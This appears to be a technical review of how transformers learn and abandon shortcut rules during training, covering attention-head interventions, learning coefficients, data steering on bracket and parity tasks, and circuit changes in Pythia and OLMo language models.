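Discouraging syntactic attention during training lowered grammar accuracy from 74% to 67%, with a standard error of three points on the 67%. This supports the claim that discouraging it makes grammar harder to learn. Chen and colleagues conclude that syntactic attention is necessary for handling complex grammar, but the models without it still did much better than chance. Encouraging syntactic attention didn't raise grammar accuracy, so more of it isn't enough to improve grammar.

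The penalty also affects more than grammar. Linked words are often close together, so a model that can't attend strongly to them also loses other useful information from nearby words. The researchers accept that their intervention may have changed something closely related to syntactic attention. But they point out that when they changed when syntactic attention appeared, the improvement in grammar still came after it. That is better evidence than the order of events in a single ordinary run.

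The timing results are the most relevant to shortcuts. When the researchers discouraged syntactic attention, the loss began to fall quickly at around step 6,000, earlier than usual, apparently because the model was learning to use more distant words. If they removed the penalty well before then, syntactic attention appeared sooner and more strongly than in ordinary training. If they kept it for much longer, the usual jump did not occur. Removing the penalty during the early fall in loss produced the worst models. What a model learns first can therefore affect whether a particular attention structure forms later. The benefit of the 3,000-step penalty was small, though, and no longer significant after longer training.

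*Attention Head Specialization* (2026) finds that syntactic attention in BERT also emerges sharply as the training set grows. The amount of data may therefore affect whether this structure forms, as well as when.

*Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition* (Aoyama and Wilcox, 2025) compares the two kinds of intervention. A language model's word probabilities can help predict how long people take to read each word. These predictions improve early in training and often get worse after specialised heads form. Removing those heads one at a time from saved checkpoints gave mixed results, but discouraging the heads from forming during training reduced the later decline. Aoyama and Wilcox infer that the heads cause the decline by changing what the model learns after they form, not directly through their attention patterns. Removing heads from a saved checkpoint can't detect this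 effect on later learning.

### Measuring how much slack a solution has

In *Patterning*, Wang and Murfet (2026) intervene on the training data. They estimate how each example affects the network's internal structure, then change the data to favour the structure they want. The method requires two measurements.

The local learning coefficient describes how precisely the weights need to be set. Let $V(\varepsilon)$ be the volume of nearby weight settings whose loss is within *ε* of the minimum. The coefficient measures how much this volume shrinks when the tolerance is halved:

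$$\lambda = \lim_{\varepsilon \to 0}\log_2 \frac{V(\varepsilon)}{V(\varepsilon/2)}.$$

Suppose the loss is $w^2$ for a single weight *w*. The loss stays below *ε* when *w* is between $-\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ and $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, so halving *ε* shrinks this range by a factor of $\sqrt{2}$, and the coefficient is 1/2. If the loss is $w^4$, which is flatter near zero, the coefficient is 1/4. A weight that has no effect on the loss adds nothing to the coefficient. A low coefficient therefore means that the weights can change a lot without raising the loss much.

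In Bayesian statistics, if two solutions fit *n* training examples equally well, the one with the lower learning coefficient is more probable by a factor of roughly $n^{\Delta\lambda}$, where $\Delta\lambda$ is the difference between their coefficients. With 10,000 examples and a difference of 0.5, the odds are about 100 to 1. Ordinary training doesn't choose weights according to Bayesian probabilities, so the idea that it also favors lower coefficients is only a hypothesis.

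A susceptibility is the rate at which an internal measurement would change if one example counted slightly more in training. Wang and Murfet estimate it without retraining by making small random changes to a trained model's weights and checking which examples' losses rise and fall together with the loss due to the part they are studying. A table of susceptibilities predicts what each small change in the data would do inside the model. Researchers can work backwards from the table to find the change in the data that should produce a desired result.

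### Giving repeated patterns more or less weight

The first experiment uses a two-layer language model with 3 million parameters, eight heads per layer and no MLPs. Its susceptibilities mark tokens that complete a repeated pattern, such as the second "cat" in "the cat … the cat". Wang and Murfet multiplied the training loss on the most strongly marked tokens by 0, 1, 2 or 4 and trained four models at each setting.

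With a weight of 0, almost no induction heads formed. Weights of 2 and 4 made them form earlier and match repeated patterns more strongly. Ordinary models typically had one induction head and sometimes two, while those with a weight of 4 often had three.

Unsurprisingly, a model stops learning to continue repeated patterns when its loss no longer depends on them. The susceptibilities are more useful for finding the relevant tokens, but calculating them took about 500 times as much compute as training the model.

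The change also affected more than the induction circuit. With a weight of 0, the heads responded differently to word parts, word endings, numbers and opening brackets, and overall loss on ordinary text rose. The experiment didn't include a condition that gave randomly chosen tokens a weight of 0, so it can't rule out a general effect of training on fewer tokens.

Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, include that control in a similar experiment on a billion-parameter language model. They ignored the loss on every token that an induction head could have predicted (31.7% of the training data). After 5,000 steps, the model continued repeated random sequences correctly 13.3% of the time, compared with 93.7% for an ordinary model. When they ignored the loss on the same number of tokens, chosen at random, accuracy was 93.5%, so the drop in copying came from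 which tokens they ignored.

They also used the intervention to test whether learning a task from examples in the prompt depends on the sudden formation of induction heads, since both happen early in ordinary training. With the intervention, the number of heads that ever became strong pattern-matchers fell from 12 to one. But the model learned to do tasks whose answers it couldn't copy from the prompt, such as naming a country's capital, at about the same point in training as the ordinary model. This suggests that the ability doesn't require induction heads to form suddenly.

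### Steering bracket models towards counting or nesting

Wang and Murfet's second experiment is more directly about shortcuts. It reuses Li and colleagues' bracket task, where a counting rule and a nesting rule fit all the training data equally well. They tried to favour one rule without adding any string on which the two rules disagree.

They measured susceptibilities for 1,024 training strings in 30 of Li and colleagues' models, then compared the three models closest to nesting with the three closest to counting. Two kinds of invalid string stood out:

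| Type | Example | Description | Predicted effect of adding more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost nested | `(())))` | A properly nested string followed by two extra closing brackets | Nesting solutions have less slack, so more models count |
| Almost equal | `))()` | The counts differ by two and the depth is mostly below zero | Counting solutions have less slack, so more models check nesting |

For each type, they replaced many of the ordinary invalid strings with repeated copies of newly generated ones. They trained 100 models on each dataset, using ten seeds and ten data orderings. A model that only counts scores zero on the out-of-distribution (OOD) strings.

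| Training data | Mean OOD accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original | 0.310 |
| More almost-nested strings | 0.004 |
| More almost-equal strings | 0.497 |

As predicted, the almost-nested strings raised the local learning coefficient of models that check nesting and hardly changed it for models that count, and all 100 new models learned to count.

The almost-equal strings were meant to shift the models towards nesting by raising the coefficient of counting models. Instead, the coefficient fell for both kinds of model, and it fell most for those that check nesting, so the change had made nesting easier. The *relative* preference still moved towards nesting, as the researchers' theory requires, but not in the way the susceptibilities had predicted. The researchers suggest that the change in the data may have been too large for a method that assumes tiny changes.

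Each dataset produced 100 models, so these shifts are far too large to be luck. The explanation in terms of slack is less certain, because replacing so many strings also left the new datasets with fewer kinds of invalid string and many exact repeats. Training on repeated copies of *ordinary* invalid strings would have shown how much these changes mattered.

The accuracies also give no information about attention heads. Li and colleagues' depth-tracking heads may have become rarer or more common along with the nesting rule, but Wang and Murfet didn't look for them in the new models. Final accuracies don't show whether any model started with one rule and switched to the other, either.

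### Blocking or forcing the shortcut head

None of these experiments controls a shortcut head during training to see whether the intended circuit still forms. Chou and Hoang's parity puzzle would be a good test. Two-layer models trained on it learned the sum more often when the shortcut was more reliable, but the shortcut head might have helped the successful models, held them back or made no difference.

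To block the head, a researcher could add a penalty like the one Chen and colleagues used, applied whenever a head's attention to the largest number exceeds an equal share. Clamping every head to uniform attention would be a worse test, because uniform attention could be part of the intended solution. The researcher would also need to check that the block had worked, since a model can carry out a shortcut with weak attention. If early accuracy on the adversarial split still fell to nearly zero, the model would be using the largest number in some other way.

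To force the head, the researcher could make one first-layer head put all its attention on the largest number throughout training and leave everything else free to learn. Together, the two interventions would separate several possibilities:

| Role of the shortcut head | If blocked | If forced |
|---|---|---|
| It helps the model learn which numbers are odd | Fewer models learn the sum | About as many do |
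| It has to turn into a head for the intended rule | Fewer | Fewer |
| It takes up capacity that the sum needs | More, or sooner | Fewer |
| It has no influence on the intended circuit | About as many | About as many |

Forcing a head's attention also leaves the model with one fewer head for other purposes. For comparison, the researcher could force a head to attend to the *smallest* number, whose parity hardly helps predict the label. If that reduced the success rate just as much, the shortcut itself wouldn't be the cause.

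The effect of an intervention may depend as much on when it happens as on what it changes. In *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025) froze second-layer weights taken from a model trained only on a rival strategy. Induction could form in a model with these frozen weights only if they came from the middle of the other model's training. In the parity puzzle, the researcher could stop blocking or forcing the head at different epochs. If the shortcut's only benefit is to help the model learn which numbers are odd, blocking the head should do much less harm once the OV circuit already separates odd numbers from even ones.

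## Does the shortcut circuit disappear, and can it come back?

When a parity model starts to get adversarial lists right, training may have removed the shortcut circuit, rebuilt it to carry out the intended rule with the same heads, or left it running while other parts of the model override it. The model's answers alone don't show which of these happened. In all three cases, the shortcut may return later in training.

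Two interventions would help separate these cases. A researcher could first find the heads that carried the parity of the largest number at an early checkpoint and patch them again at a later one, using lists that contain equally many odd numbers but differ in whether the largest is odd. She could then switch off the heads that carry the sum. If the shortcut still works, the model would get almost every adversarial list wrong, but if it has no other rule, it would do no better than chance.

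| Shortcut circuit | What the early shortcut heads carry later | Adversarial accuracy without the sum heads |
|---|---|---|
| Removed | Neither signal | About 50% |
| Rebuilt | The sum | About 50% |
| Left in place but suppressed | The parity of the largest number | Near 0% |
| Restored later | The parity of the largest number, after a period without it | Near 0%, as in the intact model |

A restored shortcut could also use different heads, so the patching should cover all of them.

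Chou and Hoang labelled 96–100% of heads in their two-layer models robust at the moment of generalization. This suggests that the heads were rebuilt, but a shortcut head that was only suppressed could also pass the ablation half of their test. If a later layer cancels the head's signal, zeroing the head removes the signal but not the cancellation, so the model may make mistakes on both kinds of list.

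### Late and unstable changes of rule

Some early evidence that transformers can abandon a shortcut long after mastering their training data came from grammar tasks. Several studies had concluded that ordinary transformers don't learn the hierarchical rule for forming questions, which moves the main auxiliary verb rather than simply the first one. Murty, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking of Hierarchical Structure in Vanilla Transformers*, traced much of this failure to ending training too soon, when accuracy on familiar sentences levelled off. On tasks where the earlier studies reported less than 20% accuracy on sentences that separate the two rules, longer training raised the average to about 80%.

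Murty and colleagues call the delay structural grokking. It was most common in models of intermediate depth, while very shallow and very deep models usually failed. They measured success at each depth as the share of runs whose accuracy eventually passed 80%. As with Chou and Hoang's criterion, a run counts as a success even if its accuracy later falls.

Such falls were common in the 50 runs that Qin and colleagues trained on the original question data. Every run reached 0% accuracy on the sentences that separate the rules once its training loss had converged, so all 50 were following the first-auxiliary rule at that point. Accuracy then rose, but in many runs it swung widely. To measure this, Qin and colleagues averaged the absolute change in accuracy from one checkpoint to the next. With about 150 checkpoints, a run that rose once from 0% to 100% without reversing would score about 0.007,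 and a run that flipped between the two at every checkpoint would score 1. In later experiments with different data mixtures, the stable runs all ended at either 0% or 100%.

The mix of training sentences affected both which rule the model learned and how stable training was. All the training questions fit both rules, but in half the training examples the task was to repeat a statement instead. These statements could have a clause between the subject and its verb, as in "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move". Without such statements, none of the 50 runs learned the hierarchical rule. When all the statements had this structure, most runs learned it, but replacing 1% of them with sentences that had the clause at the end made runs much less likely to learn it. More runs were unstable when the two kinds were mixed.

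The number of sentence structures among the repeated statements also mattered. With fewer than five, training was stable, but the models applied the hierarchical rule only to structures like those they had seen. With 5 to 20, accuracy oscillated, and with 50 or more, the models reliably learned the general rule. Qin and colleagues conclude that models change rules after a delay when parts of the data favour different rules. If the data favours one rule throughout, the model learns that rule directly.

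### Two rules in one network

In *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees*, Ahuja, Balachandran and colleagues (2024) found evidence that the shortcut and intended circuits are both present when accuracy swings between 0% and 100%, and that the swings come from changes in the balance between them. This explanation is simpler than training repeatedly destroying and rebuilding a circuit, which could also produce such swings.

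The researchers used the same question task and models with 48 attention heads. They froze a model's weights, attached a gate to each head, and trained the gates to keep some heads and zero the rest. In one search, they looked for heads that followed the hierarchical rule, using 100 of the sentences on which the rules give different answers. In another, they looked for heads that got the training data right but those sentences wrong. At training step 15,000, the full model scored 30% on sentences that distinguish the rules. The first search found a subnetwork that scored 100% on them, and the second found one that scored 0% but was still perfect on familiar sentences.

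Ahuja and colleagues repeated the searches every 1,000 steps. The shortcut subnetwork first appeared around step 6,000 and the hierarchical one around step 9,000, when the whole model scored only 5%. Both remained detectable for most of the 300,000 steps, even as the model's answers moved towards the hierarchical rule. The same searches found neither subnetwork in untrained networks, so the gates weren't creating the rules from random weights.

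The shortcut seems to survive only if the data never contradicts it. When Ahuja and colleagues added 10,000 examples that fit only the hierarchical rule to the original 100,000, they could no longer find a shortcut subnetwork at any stage of training, even after trying 128 search settings. But the shortcut apparently never formed in these grammar models, so the result doesn't show whether contradictory examples can remove a shortcut circuit that already exists. That question matters for the parity task at *r* = 0.9, where about a tenth of the examples contradict the shortcut but the models clearly learned it first.

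Pruning can also miss rules in models with few heads. In models with one head per layer, the searches found neither subnetwork, although these models averaged about 70% on the separating sentences, compared with 60% for models with four heads per layer. A failed search is therefore poor evidence that a rule is absent, particularly in models as small as Chou and Hoang's.

Finding a group of heads that can follow the shortcut alone doesn't show that the group works as a separate circuit in the intact model. The model might implement the intended rule by computing the shortcut's output and then correcting it. Removing the correcting heads would then leave heads that follow the shortcut, even though the intact model had only one circuit.

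*The Heuristic Core* (Bhaskar, Friedman and Chen, 2024) examines BERT trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The model can take a shortcut by answering yes if the sentences share most of their words, but this fails on pairs such as "The doctor advised the president" and "The president advised the doctor". When the researchers pruned the trained model in many different ways, nine heads appeared in every subnetwork, including those that failed on such pairs. These heads were already present before the model began to generalize, and four of them attended to repeated words.

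Removing these nine heads greatly lowered accuracy on the misleading pairs. It should have helped if the heads only carried out a suppressed shortcut. The number of components needed to match the full model on those pairs also rose as the model learned to handle them. Bhaskar and colleagues infer that later heads build on the simple features that the nine heads compute. The shortcut's parts stay in use, so this case falls between rebuilding and suppression.

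### A leftover first-symbol check

Li and colleagues suspect that some of their bracket classifiers contain a leftover circuit. Of the 30 one-layer models trained without weight decay, 18 accepted unfamiliar strings that began with an opening bracket and rejected the rest. These models scored about 55% on the out-of-distribution (OOD) test because about 55% of its strings begin with a closing bracket. All 60 one-layer models trained with weight decay used the counting rule.

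The first-symbol rule would be useful early in training because it gets about 75% of the training strings right. Many one-layer models that ended up counting also seem to have passed through a stage with OOD accuracy close to 55%. Li and colleagues therefore suggest that the models learn a first-symbol circuit early, and that it later becomes unnecessary on familiar strings but remains unless weight decay removes it. They call such a circuit vestigial.

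The evidence for the earlier stage is incomplete. Li and colleagues could check individual answers at only five saved checkpoints per run. At those checkpoints, one-layer models with OOD accuracy between 54% and 56% nearly always followed the first-symbol rule. Between checkpoints, the researchers had only accuracy, which doesn't identify the rule on its own because deeper models passed through the same range without following it. The researchers also didn't isolate a first-symbol circuit by ablation or patching, so its existence is a hypothesis based on the models' behaviour and the effect of weight decay.

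Li and colleagues propose that the models suppress the circuit on familiar strings, but suppression may not be necessary. Consider the compound rule "accept a string if its counts are equal *and* it starts with an opening bracket":

| String | Equal counts? | Starts with an opening bracket? | Compound rule | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `(())` | Yes | Yes | Accept | Training |
| `((()` | No | Yes | Reject | Training |
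| `())(` | Yes | Yes | Accept | OOD test |
| `))((` | Yes | No | Reject | OOD test |

This rule gets every training string right, because all properly nested strings start with an opening bracket. Every out-of-distribution string has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, so only the first symbol matters on those strings. A model could therefore apply the same rule everywhere and still appear to switch to a cruder one on unfamiliar input.

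The first-symbol check could still be a remnant of early training, since counting alone is enough for perfect training accuracy. Researchers could test whether the model suppresses it by comparing invalid training strings that have the same count of each bracket but different first symbols. If the check is always active, the model should more confidently reject strings that start with a closing bracket. If the model suppresses the check on familiar input, the first symbol should make little difference.

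### A circuit rebuilt for another strategy

Singh and colleagues' work on "strategy coopetition" provides the clearest evidence of rebuilding. As in their earlier labelling task, a two-layer transformer is given labelled images of two characters and has to label a third image of one of those characters. But here each character keeps the same label throughout training, so the model can either copy the label from the sequence or use the label stored in its weights.

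Swapping the labels shows which strategy dominates. Suppose that in training, *A* always had label 3 and *B* always had label 7. In the sequence *A 7 B 3 A*, copying the label from the sequence gives 7, and recalling the label from training gives 3. Early in training, the models copied, using induction heads. Both strategies were present between about 3 million and 20 million training sequences, after which recall took over. The final strategy, which Singh and colleagues call context-constrained in-weights learning, was a form of recall that worked only if the correct label appeared somewhere in the sequence, whichever character it was next to.

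Induction and constrained recall both need a second-layer head that attends to the right label and copies it to the output. Induction finds that label through first-layer heads that attend to the previous token. As the models moved to constrained recall, the first-layer heads at the label positions began to attend to the label itself.

Singh and colleagues confirmed this by exchanging layers between checkpoints of the same run. Once the second layer had formed, replacing it at any checkpoint with the version from the end of training hardly changed the model's balance between copying and recall. When they kept the first layer and embeddings from one checkpoint and took the rest of the model from later ones, the balance stayed where it had been at the earlier checkpoint. The change of strategy therefore came from the first layer and embeddings, while the second layer kept its function.

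The shared layer also helps explain why copying appears at all. When labels changed from sequence to sequence, so only copying could work, models trained from scratch spent a long time on a plateau. They learned quickly if the researchers gave them a finished second layer and output matrix from an ordinary run. That run had used induction earlier, which might explain the benefit, but second layers from the middle of a run where copying was never possible also helped.

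Copying doesn't seem to be necessary for constrained recall, though. When Singh and colleagues prevented first-layer heads from attending to the previous token throughout training, copying never appeared, but constrained recall developed on nearly the same schedule. An early strategy can therefore share parts with a later one without being a necessary step towards it. Copying also can only emerge before the model has fully learned constrained recall. After a model had fully learned recall from data that allowed no other strategy, switching it to the ordinary data didn't produce copying.

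### What makes copying last

Singh and colleagues summarize the interaction in a small model with four vectors. Vectors $b$ and $c$ stand for the shared second layer, $a$ for the first-layer part that copying needs and $d$ for the part that recall needs. If $E_1$ is the squared error of the product of $a$, $b$ and $c$, and $E_2$ is that of $d$, $b$ and $c$, the loss is

$$L = (E_1 + \mu)\,E_2 + \alpha\,\lVert a \otimes d\rVert^2.$$

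The last term, the competition term, raises the loss when the model keeps both $a$ and $d$. Copying forms first because $a$ has 20 entries to learn and $d$ has 160. Once $E_1$ reaches zero, the first term is $\mu E_2$. If $\mu$ is positive, the model can still reduce its loss by learning $d$, and the competition term then pushes $a$ back to zero. If $\mu$ is zero, learning more of $d$ would not reduce the loss, so copying stays.

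This suggested that copying would last if it were as accurate as recall. In the ordinary data, the third image is a different drawing of one of the two characters, so an induction head has to match images that aren't identical. When the researchers made the matching images identical, copying remained dominant to the end of training. Copying also showed no sign of declining in a 12-layer model with MLPs.

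Copying is the only strategy that works when characters have new labels. If the designers want a model that can handle new labels, ordinary training moved these models away from the intended rule. Gibson and colleagues' models similarly replaced induction with recall of their training chains. In both cases, the later strategy fitted the training data better, but that doesn't guarantee it will work on other data.

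### Regression after generalization

Some of Chou and Hoang's parity models learned the intended rule and then lost it. With the stronger weight decay of 0.4, 21 of the 30 two-layer, two-head runs at *r* = 0.9 reached 100% adversarial accuracy, but 15 of those 21 fell back to near-shortcut performance. The success rate is 70% by the researchers' criterion, but 20% if only the six runs that kept the rule are counted.

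The stricter criterion also weakens the evidence that imbalance helps at this weight decay. One of the 30 runs at *r* = 0.5 reached 100%. If that run later regressed, the comparison is six lasting successes against none. If it held, the comparison is six against one, a gap that chance would produce about one time in ten.

The low adversarial scores after regression mean that the shortcut is determining the answers again, because a model that had only lost the intended rule would be guessing. Training accuracy would show whether the model had also memorised the training lists on which the shortcut fails. It would be about 90% with the shortcut alone and 100% if the model had memorised those exceptions too.

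At the lower weight decay of 0.1, the evidence for regression comes mainly from the heads. In two-layer models, the average share of robust heads fell from 0.97–1.00 when the models generalized to 0.63–0.67 at the end of training. A third of the runs may have lost all their robust heads, or every run may have lost some. The plotted accuracy curves don't show which happened because they stop when a run first reaches 100%.

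Losing a robust head doesn't necessarily mean that the shortcut has returned, because redundant heads can also fail the test. The final attention measurements suggest that few runs with one head per layer returned fully to the shortcut. In the 16 that had generalized, the attention weight on the largest number averaged only 0.15, compared with 0.54 in the runs that never did. If a return to the shortcut brought the weight back to 0.54, at most four of the 16 could have returned, even if the weight was zero in all the others. Each figure comes from a single test list, though, and a model can use a number even when it attends to it weakly.

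Chou and Hoang call the falls "slingshot regression" but don't identify their cause. Weight decay could favour a shortcut with smaller weights, as the circuit-efficiency argument suggests, but networks can also stop generalizing without weight decay. In *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking*, Prakash and Martin (2026) kept training a modular-addition transformer and an attention-free image classifier long after both had generalized. Accuracy on new examples collapsed while training accuracy stayed perfect.

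When the image classifier was trained without weight decay, the collapse came between one million and ten million steps. Adding weight decay made the collapse smaller, but the regressions in the parity task accompanied stronger weight decay, so the collapse and the regressions may have different causes. Prakash and Martin link the collapse to unusual patterns in the weight matrices, but their tasks don't include a known shortcut that could return.

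A strategy that generalizes can come back too. When Singh and colleagues added MLPs to their two-layer models and used five images per character instead of 20, copying appeared, faded and then returned. They restricted their main circuit analysis to models without MLPs, so it isn't clear whether the same heads did the copying both times.

For the parity models, a search over heads could test whether a leftover shortcut circuit makes regression more likely. A model with two layers and two heads per layer has four heads, so there are only 16 subsets to keep. Researchers could try all of them at the checkpoint where adversarial accuracy first reaches 100%, and look for a subset that scores near zero on the adversarial split but stays accurate on shortcut-consistent lists. If such subsets were more common in runs that later regressed, that would suggest that the shortcut circuit had remained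 in the model and later began to determine its answers again.

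## Do these accounts hold for language models trained on text?

No study has yet followed a large language model's attention heads from a known shortcut to the intended rule, but researchers have traced parts of such a change. In one case, some heads push a model towards a wrong answer until another head learns to suppress that answer. In other cases, a model's answers shift from following a crude rule to following a better one, but the heads responsible are unknown. The best-understood shortcut circuit comes from a fully trained model that still relied on the shortcut.

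### Induction heads and the bump in the loss

Olsson and colleagues followed 34 transformers through training on text. They measured how much the models learned from context by comparing the loss on the 500th token of a passage with the loss on the 50th. Between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training, the difference grew from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 nats (the unit of loss when the logarithms are natural), then stayed there. Induction heads formed in the same window, and the loss curve had a small bump. One-layer models, which can't normally form induction heads, showed neither the increase nor the bump.

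The evidence that induction heads caused the improvement in learning from context gets weaker as the models get larger. In small models without MLPs, ablating (switching off) these heads removed almost all of this learning. In small models with MLPs, ablation showed that the heads contribute to it but only suggested that they account for most of it. Olsson and colleagues ran no ablations on their full-size models, so the evidence there is mainly that the heads formed at about the same time as the improvement.

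One of their experiments did intervene during training. It let each head blend a token's key with the previous token's key, so the model no longer had to build a previous-token head. With this change, one-layer models also learned from context, and deeper models did so earlier, although the change made less difference in larger models.

None of this is a shift from a shortcut to an intended rule. Induction is itself only a rule of thumb on ordinary text. For example, after the bump, the models got worse at predicting "Potter" after "Mrs" in a passage where "Dursley" had twice followed "Mrs".

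A later paper, *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (2026), compares when induction heads and attention sinks form. In an attention sink, heads put most of their attention on the first token. In two models of about a billion parameters trained on the same web text, one pattern formed after 10 to 20 times as many tokens as the other, so they can't be a single event.

Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, found that many function-vector heads, which carry a representation of the task that a prompt's examples illustrate, started out behaving like induction heads. Their induction scores fell as their function-vector scores rose, and no head changed in the opposite direction. These heads seem to shift from literal copying to something more abstract, but the scores alone don't show that the model's answers changed as a result.

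### The same algorithm with different heads

Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, followed whole circuits instead of one kind of head. They used Pythia, a family of open language models, each with 154 public checkpoints, and studied models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters over 300 billion tokens of training. They looked for the circuits behind four tasks: completing a sentence with the name that appears only once, choosing a pronoun to fit a name, giving a war an end year later than its start year, and choosing a verb form that agrees with its subject.

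The main types of head appeared at similar points in training whatever the model's size. Induction heads formed soon after 2 billion tokens. Name-mover heads, which copy the right name to the output, formed between 2 and 8 billion tokens, during or just before the models learned the name task. But individual heads didn't always keep the same function. In the 160-million-parameter model, one head became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped acting as one at about 30 billion, without a matching fall in performance.

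Tigges and colleagues divided the name circuit into three steps to check whether the algorithm had changed too. Some heads detect the repeated name, others use this information to steer attention away from it, and a last group copies the right name or suppresses the wrong one. At each checkpoint, they ablated the heads chosen for one step and compared the effect with that of ablating every head that could have performed the step. The chosen heads generally accounted for more than half of the full effect, and for more than 70% in the last step. These shares stayed fairly steady through training.

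The measurements begin only once all the types of head are present, so they show that the algorithm lasts after it forms but couldn't have detected an earlier, different rule.

*The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (Yao, Boguraev and colleagues, 2026) looked more closely at the agreement task in a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model and ten training runs of a 410-million-parameter one. Early in training, every model preferred singular verbs regardless of the subject. By step 2,000, less than 2% of the way through training, the smaller models got a median of 96.9% of sentence pairs right. Yet no model had the same three leading heads at step 2,000 and at the end of training.

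In the billion-parameter model, two heads in the last layer at first carried the subject's number to the position where the model predicts the verb. By step 18,000, a head two layers earlier had become the most important, and neurons that had used the old route gradually switched to the new one. The change brought no visible benefit on these sentences, as accuracy fell from 99.0% at step 2,000 to 94.8% at the end.

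A change in which heads a model uses is therefore weak evidence that its rule has changed. In the parity puzzle, results on the adversarial split show independently that the rule changed, whereas these language models seem to have kept the same rule while different heads came to implement it. Their earlier change from always choosing the singular to real agreement looks more like abandoning a shortcut, but Yao and colleagues focus on what happened afterwards.

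### Copying the wrong name first

The closest match to the small-model picture comes from an early stage of the name task. Dahiya and Blondin (2026), in *Copying Before Suppression*, found that Pythia models temporarily prefer the repeated name, which is the wrong answer. In the 160-million-parameter model, accuracy in a choice between the two names fell to 31.7% at step 2,000, while the overall loss on ordinary text kept falling. Accuracy later rose close to 100%. It also fell below chance in all nine further runs with different seeds, data orders or starting weights.

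Dahiya and Blondin looked for the heads behind the wrong answer by selecting those whose ablation helped, then tested them on sentences with new names and templates. They ablated each head by replacing its output with its average over sentences that had no repeated name. The logit difference between the right and wrong names had averaged −0.75 at step 2,000, and the ablation raised it by 0.80. The gains were smaller in the larger models, 0.29 with 410 million parameters and 0.38 with a billion.

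A second test changed only what these heads read at the first mention of the repeated name, making it look like a different name. The heads then supported the substituted name, so they were copying a name's identity. The low point comes after about 4 billion training tokens, around when induction heads form, but timing alone doesn't show that the copying heads are induction heads.

The head that does most to suppress the repeated name in the finished 160-million-parameter model was almost inactive at step 2,000, when it gave the name's second mention 0.9% of its attention. That share rose to 85% by step 3,000 and 93% by the end of training. Dahiya and Blondin transplanted the finished head's query, key, value and output weights into the step-2,000 model. Accuracy rose from 32% to 69%, and the logit difference moved about 35% of the way to its final value. In the two larger models, the same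 transplant closed 68% and 41% of the gap.

*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) reports a similar effect on other tasks. When the researchers forced a few heads at an earlier checkpoint to use a later checkpoint's attention patterns, the earlier model's performance caught up with the later one's. The matrix-completion model in *Abrupt Learning in Transformers* did not improve with transplanted attention weights, so in these language models the rest of the network was presumably closer to being able to use the later attention patterns.

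The copying probably survives in the finished model. When noise replaced the 160-million-parameter model's state at the first mention of the repeated name, the logit difference improved by 2.15 at step 2,000 and by 2.08 at the end of training. Something at that position apparently still supports the wrong name, which suggests that training suppressed the copying rather than removed it. This evidence is indirect because the noise erases everything the model stores there.

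Copying a recent name also isn't quite a shortcut in the sense of the parity puzzle. It gives the wrong answer on every test sentence, so the test can't show how often copying helps on ordinary text. Dahiya and Blondin leave open why copying develops first. They altered saved checkpoints, and answering that question would require changing the data or intervening during training.

### Changes of rule seen only in the answers

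Chan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison*, asked models questions such as which of two countries is larger. At each checkpoint, they used a regression to test whether each country's frequency in the training data, its position in the question, or its true size best predicted the answers. In models with 163 million parameters, frequency was the best predictor at first, then position, then true size.

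Choosing the more frequent country is a shortcut because frequency correlates with area (0.62 on logarithmic scales). The middle stage looks more like a default than a shortcut, because always choosing the first country, or always the last, is right only half the time.

Chan and colleagues also changed the training data. The models went through all three stages when comparison sentences made up 0.1% of it. With 0.01% or none, they never got past the position stage, and with 1% they went straight from the frequency stage to the correct answer. Making all countries about equally common in the natural text weakened the frequency stage. Because these experiments changed the data directly, they are good evidence that the data shapes the stages.

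The stages appeared in the same order in OLMo-2, a family of open models with up to 32 billion parameters, although not every model went through every stage on every task. This is the closest result to a shortcut-to-intended shift in a large language model, but the regression describes the models' answers, not their attention heads. The correct rule could have replaced the frequency circuit or developed alongside it. Late in training, the small models were still more accurate when the right answer was the more frequent country, which suggests that some of the shortcut remained.

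A model can also stop following a better rule late in training and then return to it. In one test from *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (Wen, Wu and colleagues, 2026), the prompt lists sums whose answers happen to run 1, 2, 3, and ends with 68 − 60. The correct answer is 8, but a model that continues the sequence will answer 4. The 32-billion-parameter OLMo 3 scored 81% after 2.17 trillion tokens, 0% after 2.19 trillion and 81.7% after 2.21 trillion. A single extra training step hardly changed the model's answers, and averaging the weights of five checkpoints reduced the swings without removing them.

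These swings resemble those in the question-formation models. The researchers suggest that general circuits compete with shallow ones for limited capacity, but their evidence is behavioural. Switching off the heads that continue sequences in the checkpoint that scored 0% could test this idea. If accuracy returned, the arithmetic circuit must still have been there.

Two studies of grammar give further signs that models learn and lose rules during pretraining. *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models* (2026) follows models with 35 to 130 million parameters and tests whether they handle grammar in phrases from the training text before they can handle it in new phrases. *Natural Ungrokking* (2026) examines linguistic rules that models learn and then lose, and its experiments varied how much of the data supported a rule. Reducing support destroyed the rule, as predicted, but increasing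 support did not rescue it, contrary to prediction.

### Circuits during fine-tuning

Fine-tuning, the shorter training that adapts a language model to particular tasks, is easier to follow because researchers can save as many checkpoints as they like. In *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Pythia-1.4B on maths tasks it had previously done badly on. On three of the tasks, connections entered or left the circuit at two to three times the rate of the heads and MLPs they join. Part of this difference may come from how the changes are counted, since a head stays in the circuit as long as one of its connections does.

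The circuits reproduced most of the model's behaviour even before fine-tuning, when its accuracy was low. They may have been following a cruder rule then, but comparing which connections changed can't identify it.

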